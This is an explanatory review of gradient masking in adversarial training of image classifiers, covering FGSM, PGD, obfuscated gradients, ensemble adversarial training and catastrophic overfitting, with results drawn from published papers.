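# Gradient masking in adversarial training, and whether generated adversarial examples prevent it

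## What are adversarial training and gradient masking?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier to resist inputs deliberately altered to fool it. For each training input, a program searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the altered input with its correct label. The program usually computes this change from the classifier's gradients, which measure how quickly the error rises or falls as each input value changes. Gradient masking occurs when these gradients do not lead to harmful changes even though such changes exist. The classifier can then score well on tests that rely on its gradients and still be easy to fool by other means.

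Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and output a probability for each possible label. The experiments often use the same few collections of pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in many more classes.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

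An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed within a permitted limit so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have not settled on one definition, and Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term, prefers one without the limit, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. A claim of robustness needs the limit, though, because an attacker who may change anything can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the label "dog" is then correct. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the altered picture be close to the original under some measure of distance and that the model's label for it differ from the true one. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the practice to 2004, before the term existed, when Dalvi and co-authors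 fooled linear spam filters by editing the e-mails.

The budget, written ε, is the largest permitted change. Researchers can measure a change by the number of pixels it alters, by the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, or by the largest change to any one pixel. Work on adversarial training mostly uses the last measure, which lets every pixel's value rise or fall by up to ε, independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues use a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels a pixel can take, too little for a person to notice.

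Changes this small do damage because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Moving each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε. When the paper tested this on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, changes with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

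A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters and gradients. A transfer attack needs neither, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and applies them to the target. This works because different models often misclassify the same altered input. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a transfer attack against a digit classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online. They sent it synthetic inputs, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

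A gradient-free attack uses only the target model's outputs. The simplest version tries random changes within the budget and keeps the most damaging one. SPSA, a more efficient method that appears in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at nearby inputs. Papers often group transfer and gradient-free attacks together as "black-box" attacks.

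### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over model parameters of a maximum over permitted changes, a form with a long history in robust optimization. For a training set of N examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)\right]$$

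Here θ is the model's parameters, xᵢ is the i-th training input and yᵢ is its correct label. Later formulas for a single input drop the i. The sum and the factor 1/N average over the training set. The change to the i-th input is δᵢ, and 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes, usually all those with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It is commonly the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

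The search inside the brackets is the inner maximization, which attacks the current model on one input. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the result of that attack. If the true inner maximum is small for an input, no permitted change to that input fools the model, because the maximum covers all of them. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, but in practice training uses an approximate search. A neural network's loss is not a concave function of the input, so a search that climbs the loss may stop far below the maximum.

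The cheapest common choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one number for each pixel. The sign function keeps only each number's sign, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss at x. This is the most damaging change allowed for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. It may not be when the loss is curved, because the method assumes that the slope at x holds across the whole permitted range.

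Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on these examples, giving equal weight to the loss on the original input and the loss on its FGSM version. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the gain depended on the direction of the changes. However, the test used the same attack as the training, so the low error rate is little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

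Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget around the original x. (The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss.) The attack recomputes the gradient at each new point, so it can follow a curve in the loss that FGSM would miss. The search may begin at x itself or at a random point within the budget, and an attacker may repeat it from many such points. Using this attack throughout training requires one gradient computation per step for every input.

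To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as strong evidence that gradient methods can solve the inner problem well enough for training, but conceded that isolated maxima with much larger loss could still exist. Because every run followed gradients, the experiment gives much weaker information about regions that gradients do not lead to than about where gradient methods end up.

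### Gradient masking

The term comes from the same paper by Papernot and colleagues, which first circulated in February 2016 and appeared in conference proceedings in April 2017. They applied it to defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest stored training example. A tiny change to the input almost never alters which stored example is closest, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. Adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often still fool the original. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey by Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman, explains the choice of term by noting that defences at the time tried to make a model less sensitive by shrinking its gradients during training.

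Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, illustrate the flaw with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is switched to report only "airplane". Before the switch, an attacker could make small changes to the picture and see from the percentages which ones moved the classifier toward "cat". Afterward, small changes no longer affect the output, so the attacker loses that information. But the classifier still makes all the same errors, because it labels as "cat" every altered picture that it labeled as "cat" before the switch.

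Papernot and colleagues found this pattern in defensive distillation, a defence that many then considered promising. It trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network instead of on plain labels, which smooths the resulting model. FGSM largely failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but it succeeded at every distillation setting they tried when they computed the examples on an undistilled substitute and transferred them. They hypothesised that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training points but has little effect on gradients further away.

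Distillation masks gradients, though no one designed it to. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) observes that training a model only to resist attack can apparently produce masking fairly easily. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) demonstrated in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that adversarial training with a single gradient step can also mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguish this learned masking from masking caused by how a defence is built. They call the second type obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds.

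A gradient is shattered if it does not exist or is wrong. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel flip none of the digits, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding unchanged but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

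Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons in a network each time it runs, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable. An attack that combined the gradients of ten runs at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. One defence can obfuscate gradients in more than one way. This one also divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode, and the attackers had to fix that as well.

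Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the computation is very long. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural pictures look like, to clean each picture before classification. A gradient must pass back through the whole cleaning process and can shrink or grow until it is useless. PixelDefend's designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 9% by approximating the cleaning step when computing gradients. In all, they examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and broke six of the seven completely.

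Ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. After normal training, these networks often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, because floating-point numbers have limited precision. Some of the gradients were then zero, so the attacks could not use them to find adversarial examples. A modified loss function restored usable gradients.

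Gradients can also be partly useful, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. Partial masking appears even in a very small example.

### An example with one number

Suppose a classifier with two possible labels receives a single input, which an attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1. Let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = 0.1 - 0.2\,\delta + 3\,\max(\delta, 0)^2$$

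If L is the cross-entropy loss, the probability of the correct label is e⁻ᴸ. The classifier errs once L exceeds about 0.69, because that probability is then below one half.

| Change δ | Loss | Probability of the correct label | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | 74% | left end of the range |
| 0 | 0.10 | 90% | the original input |
| 0.033 | 0.097 | 91% | lowest loss |
| 0.48 | 0.69 | 50% | errors begin |
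| 1 | 2.90 | 6% | true maximum |

The gradient at δ = 0 is −0.2, so FGSM moves the full budget to the left, to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.3 and the classifier is still right. The maximum loss, 2.9, is at δ = 1. PGD with small steps from δ = 0 also fails, since the slope is negative at every point on its path. A random start helps because the loss rises to the right of δ = 0.033, and a search that begins anywhere above that point climbs to δ = 1. With starting points spread evenly over the range, this happens about 48% of the time. Ten independent starts would all fail only about once in 700 attempts.

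The gradient of this loss exists everywhere, contains no randomness, and correctly describes the loss nearby, but it is a bad guide to the rest of the range. An attack that estimates the slope at δ = 0 from outputs very close by would also get roughly −0.2 and go left, so avoiding gradients does not solve the problem by itself. Random draws from the whole range do work here, because 26% of the permitted changes cause an error. This does not carry over to pictures, which have many more values to change (3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture). If an error required just ten of those values each to fall within its own favourable 26%, a random draw would succeed about once in 700,000 tries.

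FGSM found a loss of only 0.3 and missed the loss of 2.9, so its failure doesn't show that no adversarial example exists. A successful attack proves that one exists by producing it, but a failed attack leaves the question open because the loss that any attack reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum.

The same gap appears in robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives the common version, in which the attack is PGD with a fixed number of steps. If every input in a test set had the loss curve above, robust accuracy would be 100% under FGSM and about 52% under PGD with one random start, even though every input has an adversarial example within the budget. Training on FGSM examples would use only the perturbation at δ = −1, where the classifier is already correct, so the error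 at δ = 1 could remain after training.

A second neural network, a generator, could replace the gradient search. It would learn from the whole training set to output changes that raise the classifier's loss. Would training on these changes make the classifier withstand every permitted change, or would the generator end up missing the damaging ones, as FGSM misses δ = 1?

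## How does single-step training teach a model to hide its gradients?

FGSM needs only one gradient per example, which suits it to training on large datasets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used single-step attacks to extend adversarial training from small datasets such as MNIST to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and replaced half of the pictures in each batch with altered versions. They altered each picture with a variant of FGSM that takes one gradient step toward the label the network rated least likely. The budget for each step was drawn at random, up to 16 brightness levels. At the full budget, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 73.9% of pictures altered in this way, against 29.5% for a network with ordinary training. They also tried training on multi-step examples, which took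 more computation and brought no benefit.

A multi-step attack with the same budget reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues still expected some protection in practice, because multi-step examples transferred poorly between models and an attacker who cannot see a network's parameters may have to rely on transfer. Tramèr and colleagues tested the same network and found that even single-step examples generated on other models fooled it more often than those generated on the network itself. They explained this result in terms of the training loss.

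### Two kinds of minimum

When FGSM replaces the inner maximization, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\theta,\, x_i^{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The FGSM example now carries a θ because it depends on the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for a sufficiently flexible family of models, this problem has at least two very different global minima. At the first, the parameters θ* satisfy

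$$L(\theta^*, x^{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

Here FGSM comes close to the worst permitted change, and even that change does little harm, so the model is robust. At the second,

$$L(\theta^*, x^{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$$

Here ≪ means "much smaller than". The loss on the FGSM example is again close to zero, but another change within the budget produces a large loss. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. Single-step training measures only the left-hand side of each condition, so its loss can be equally low in both cases.

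Single-step training can reach the degenerate minimum because the parameters determine both how the model classifies an altered picture and, through the gradient, which altered picture it trains on. In ordinary training the examples are fixed, so the only way to lower the loss is to classify them better. In single-step training the loss also falls if the gradient changes so that FGSM produces a harmless picture. This can happen without an explicit goal of weakening FGSM. Training lowers the loss at one altered point per picture and does not directly constrain it elsewhere within the budget, which is why the error at δ = 1 could survive training in the earlier example with one number.

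Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its stated objective by means that its designers did not intend.

A simpler failure would be memorisation. A classifier might learn to recognise FGSM's changes and undo their effect, but examples computed on it should then still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues checked this with Inception ResNet v2, a related network that had only ordinary training and misclassified 19.6% of the original pictures. Single-step examples computed on the standard Inception v3 raised its error to 38.0%, while those computed on the adversarially trained v3 raised it only to 30.8%. Inception ResNet v2 had never seen an adversarial example, so it could not have memorised any, and the smaller increase shows that adversarial training had made the attack itself weaker.

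### The loss around an ImageNet picture

Three measurements on Inception v3 show what changed. All compare the standard network with the adversarially trained one.

| Measurement | Standard v3 | Adversarially trained v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of the single-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of single-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Mean gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

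The approximation ratio compares the loss after a single step with the maximum loss within the budget. Since nobody knows the true maximum, Tramèr and colleagues used the loss from an iterative attack instead, averaged over 1,000 test images. They write that the single-step attack "gets within 19% of the optimum loss" on the standard network, and they give a figure of 7% for the adversarially trained one. The wording is ambiguous, but the figures make sense as the share of the optimum loss that the single step reached. They call the change to 7% a drop and treat it as evidence that a linear approximation fits the trained network less well. They also describe a change from 17% to 0% on MNIST as a degradation. Read literally, the wording would mean that the attack fell 19% short on the standard network and only 7% short on the trained one, so adversarial training would have improved the attack.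 However, their remark that the 19% makes the attack a good candidate for training is hard to square with the first reading. The iterative attack may also have missed the true maximum, in which case the real shares are even lower.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, one large step and many small ones would end at the same point, and the similarity would be 1. For the standard network it was 0.13, so the loss was already far from linear. After adversarial training it was 0.02, which means the single step was nearly at right angles to the change that the multi-step attack found.

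Single-step training raised the gradient norm by 70%. The norm is the length of the gradient and measures how steep the loss is at the original picture. If the approximation ratio was low because training had flattened the loss around each picture, leaving little gradient to follow, the norm should have fallen. Papernot and colleagues had suspected something like this flattening in defensive distillation. Here the loss became steeper at the original picture, and the slope there poorly predicted the loss further away.

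For example, suppose the input is a single number, the loss has a slope of 2 at the original input, and the perturbation budget is 1. Under a linear approximation, a full step would raise the loss by 2. But if the loss rises only until δ = 0.05 and then falls back, the loss after the full step is no higher than at the start. Tramèr and colleagues saw this kind of sharp curvature when they plotted the trained network's loss around individual images. One axis of each plot followed the network's own signed gradient, and the other followed a harmful direction taken from a different Inception network.

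For each of 500 correctly classified pictures, they also looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that broadly followed the gradient and caused an error. On the standard network, they found more than 50 such changes for 30% of the pictures. On the adversarially trained network, with a budget of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the pictures and at least 90 for most of the others. A tester who searched only along the gradient might therefore conclude that about 80% of the pictures were safe.

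The approximation ratio also fell in every network design tested on MNIST. In a fully connected network whose loss stayed close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. In another design, it fell from 23% to 1%, but only from 25% to 8% when training randomly deleted some input pixels, a technique called input dropout. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the deletions made the training examples more varied. Input dropout helped the other MNIST designs only marginally, and earlier work had found that it substantially lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

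Masking develops during training. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), a network was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Its losses on FGSM and PGD examples were similar early on but far apart by the end. With training on PGD examples, the gap stayed small throughout. In fast training schedules, the change can be abrupt, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Transferred examples and a random first step

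If masking has weakened attacks that use a network's own gradients, examples computed on another network may fool it more often. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, using single-step examples that changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels. For an adversarially trained Inception v3, top-1 error (the share of pictures whose highest-ranked label was wrong) was 22.0% on unaltered pictures, 26.6% on examples computed on its own gradients (a white-box attack), and 36.3% on examples computed on Inception v4 (a transfer attack). The white-box attack therefore added fewer than 5 percentage points of error, and the transfer attack added about 14.

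A white-box attacker could ignore the target's parameters and submit the examples from Inception v4, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best transfer attack. When a white-box attack does worse, as it does here, it has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. On the standard v3, the white-box attack is stronger, as expected, with 69.6% error under the single-step attack and 43.8% under examples from v4. Adversarial training cut the error by 43 points under the white-box attack but by only 7.5 points under the transferred examples.

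The source of the examples mattered little. The trained network's error was between 35% and 36% on examples from the standard v3 and from two versions of Inception ResNet v2. An adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 also had a higher error on examples from v4 (31.0%) than on its own (21.4%).

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) found the weakness using a single network design. They saved copies of a classifier at successive stages of FGSM training, then tested the final classifier on FGSM examples computed on each copy. The final classifier did worse on examples from early copies than on those from later ones. They concluded that the training had taught the network to generate weaker attacks.

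If the misleading slope is confined to a small region around the picture, an attacker can step out of that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here z is random noise with one value per pixel, and α is the size of the random step. The gradient step has size ε − α, so the total change stays within ε. For ImageNet they set α to half of ε and, as before, stepped toward the least likely label. The attack still computes only one gradient.

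The random first step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained v3. On the standard v3, the error rate rose from 69.6% to 80.0%, which suggests that the loss is somewhat less smooth near the data even without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues also compared the random-step attack with one that takes two gradient steps and no random step. The two-step attack reached only 58.3% on the adversarially trained v3, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, the two-step attack was stronger, reaching 41.6% compared with 37.5% for the random-step attack.

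Training on the new attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained on random-step examples correctly classified more than 90% of such examples, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found another way an FGSM test can mislead. When they both trained and tested Inception v3 with standard FGSM, it was more accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, even though an attack should not make pictures easier to classify. At a budget of 16 levels, it classified 87.0% of the FGSM examples correctly, compared with 76.6% of the unaltered pictures.

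FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the direction of the change depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that one gradient step produces a pattern so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. They call this label leaking, and say a label has leaked when the model correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues advise testers to use the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

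Label leaking can be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM-trained MNIST classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, far fewer than the ordinary errors caused by adversarial examples.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its experiments produced the same effect without the true label. It found that, for small budgets, the gradient at an original picture was slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at its FGSM version. A step meant to raise the loss could therefore lower it. On this account, the higher accuracy on altered pictures results from the same curvature that causes masking.

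Masking can occur even when the true label does not leak. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied was trained on steps toward the least likely label, and Kurakin and colleagues saw no higher accuracy on altered pictures than on clean ones with that method. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues used the predicted label in FGSM, and the approximation ratio still fell to 0% in two designs.

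### Training on examples from fixed models

The degenerate minimum depends on the model's influence over its own training examples. A stronger multi-step attack reduces that influence but requires more computation. Tramèr and colleagues mentioned a trained generator as another option, though they expected it to need careful tuning to avoid similar minima. They instead took some of the examples from other networks.

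Ensemble adversarial training uses several trained networks that stay fixed. For each batch, the program randomly picks either the current model or one of the fixed networks, computes single-step adversarial examples on it, and replaces half of the batch with them. The current model cannot weaken examples computed on a fixed network, and because adversarial examples often transfer between models, these should also raise its loss. The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once in advance, so a batch can take less computation on average than in ordinary single-step adversarial training. But training took more passes through the data, about 280 instead of 187 for Inception v3.

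To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained models with adversarial examples from three other networks not used in training. They used five attack methods, some single-step and some iterative, and recorded the highest error that any transferred attack caused.

| Inception v3 training | Error on original pictures | White-box single-step error | Highest error under transfer | Approximation ratio |
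|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

Compared with single-step adversarial training, ensemble training lowered the highest transfer error by about 7 points but slightly raised the error on original images. With three fixed networks, the approximation ratio almost returned to its standard value. A two-step gradient attack also outperformed the random-step attack again, further evidence that the gradients had become more useful. The third fixed network added little protection against transferred attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the examples from the model being trained, and only a small part to the examples' variety.

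They also derived a bound on the error under transfer attacks not used in training. With high probability, this error exceeds the error under the training attacks by at most a measure of how different the attacks are, plus terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. The bound is useful only if the new attack resembles those used in training.

An ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 NIPS competition. It correctly classified 95.3% of the other entrants' adversarial pictures. However, the attackers could not see its parameters, and the organisers had chosen easy pictures for this round. The network classified 97.9% of them correctly before they were altered.

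Tramèr and colleagues reported, however, that white-box iterative and random-step attacks caused about as many errors in the ensemble-trained networks as in the network with ordinary single-step adversarial training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) measured top-1 accuracy of 1.3% after ensemble training and 0.7% after ordinary training under the strongest of their white-box attacks, which used up to ten steps and a budget of 16 levels.

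The recovery in the approximation ratio is compatible with this result. The ratio measures how well a single step finds the damage, not how much damage is possible. A standard network, for example, has a relatively high ratio but almost no robustness. Ensemble training reduced masking, but its examples were still much weaker than the worst permitted change to the current model, and a model that resists them may not resist stronger ones. Examples from Inception v4 caused 36.3% error in the single-step-trained v3, while the random-step attack on v3 itself caused 64.8%.

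Kannan and colleagues also showed that the protection against transfer was limited. They computed iterative examples on a network trained on multi-step attacks with logit pairing, a method that pushes the model toward similar outputs for an original picture and its altered version. These examples cut the ensemble-trained v3's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. Tramèr and colleagues had not tested examples from a network trained on multi-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% white-box accuracy for logit pairing, but *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives reason to doubt such figures. This doubt does not affect the transfer result, because the examples succeeded against the ensemble-trained network regardless of how robust their source was.

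On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, ensemble training did worse than plain FGSM training in the test that Vivek and colleagues ran with saved copies. At a budget of 8 levels, the most damaging copy reduced accuracy to 44.0% for the FGSM-trained network and to between 35.7% and 37.4% for three ensemble-trained networks. When they also used the saved copies to generate training examples, the lowest accuracy rose to 65.4%. However, it rose further, to 67.4%, when they doubled the budget to 16 levels. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. The FGSM examples in this test must therefore have missed some of the errors at 16 levels.

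In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) later compared eight ImageNet models, including an ensemble-trained one, under the same white-box attacks. The most robust model had been trained on PGD examples computed from its own current gradients.

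## Why can fast adversarial training collapse, and what fixes it without a generator?

Tramèr and colleagues put a random step in front of FGSM, but a network trained on the result was still weak against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a slightly different random step works much better. Their training examples use the change

$$\delta = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y))\big), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^d$$

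Here d is the number of pixel values, and η gives each one its own random starting point anywhere within the budget. The gradient step has size α, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. Tramèr and colleagues' version started every pixel at the same distance and took a gradient step of ε/2. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with each version at ε = 0.3. Average accuracy under PGD was 34.6% with the older version, whose results varied greatly between runs, and 86.2% with the new one.

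For small MNIST networks, an exact solver tested robustness without relying on any attack. It determined, for each picture, whether any permitted change at ε = 0.1 would fool the network. No adversarial example existed for 96.8% of pictures, while PGD had left 97.5% correctly classified. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for fewer than 1% of the pictures, so single-step training does not always produce masking.

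On CIFAR-10, they trained an 18-layer network at a budget of 8/255 (8 brightness levels) for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Each run took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. They tested with 50 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts.

| Training method | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
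| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps (40 epochs) | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The networks that ended at 0% had been reasonably robust earlier in training, but lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs while still resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. At this budget, a random start prevented it if the step was at most about 11/255.

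Wong and colleagues suspected that fast adversarial training collapses because its examples lack variety. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Consistent with this, when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the harmful changes tended to be further below the ε limit than those for a robust network.

### The loss stops being close to linear

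Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by training on PGD examples with every pixel pushed to the edge of the budget. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD examples, so the lack of smaller changes cannot cause the collapse. They also found that the random start only moves the collapse to larger budgets. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

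One argument is that the random start helps by making the change shorter. After the projection, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping), while plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.4%. A shorter step is safer because the slope at the original picture is a better guide close to that picture.

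Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close to linear the loss is within the perturbation budget using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. In one FGSM training run at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, around epoch 23. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so little masking was visible before the collapse.

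The collapse does not need a deep network. It also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters responsible, so they penalised poor alignment directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds this term to the FGSM training loss:

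$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\,1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over training pictures and random points η within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is linear, the two gradients agree and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example with one number, the slope is negative at the original input but positive at 48% of the points in the range. The cosine at those points is −1, so the average of the term in brackets is about 0.97. GradAlign would therefore penalize such a curve, whereas FGSM training alone would not.

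At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.1% for the random start and 50.0% for training on ten-step PGD. At 16/255, it reached 28.9%, compared with 0% for the random start and 33.2% for ten-step PGD training. GradAlign did not collapse at 32/255, the largest budget tested, or when training ran for 200 epochs. These figures may be slightly inflated because Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose λ using the test sets.

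Another check for masking used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack. It lowered GradAlign's accuracy at 8/255 by 3 points to 44.5%, a normal drop for networks without serious masking. However, GradAlign training takes about three times as long as FGSM training, because the penalty contains a gradient and training must differentiate through its computation.

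### The masked minimum and the path to it

A collapsed network meets the condition for the degenerate minimum because its loss is low on FGSM examples and high elsewhere within the budget. That condition describes the end point of training, but it does not explain why the network stays robust for twenty epochs and then fails in one.

FGSM is a good attack at the start of training, so the network first learns real robustness from it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a wide single-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained 18-layer network. But this robustness is not stable, because collapse makes the network more accurate against the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues' two minima have equally low training loss, but on CIFAR-10 the robust network misclassified more than half of the FGSM examples, while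 the collapsed one misclassified only 13%.

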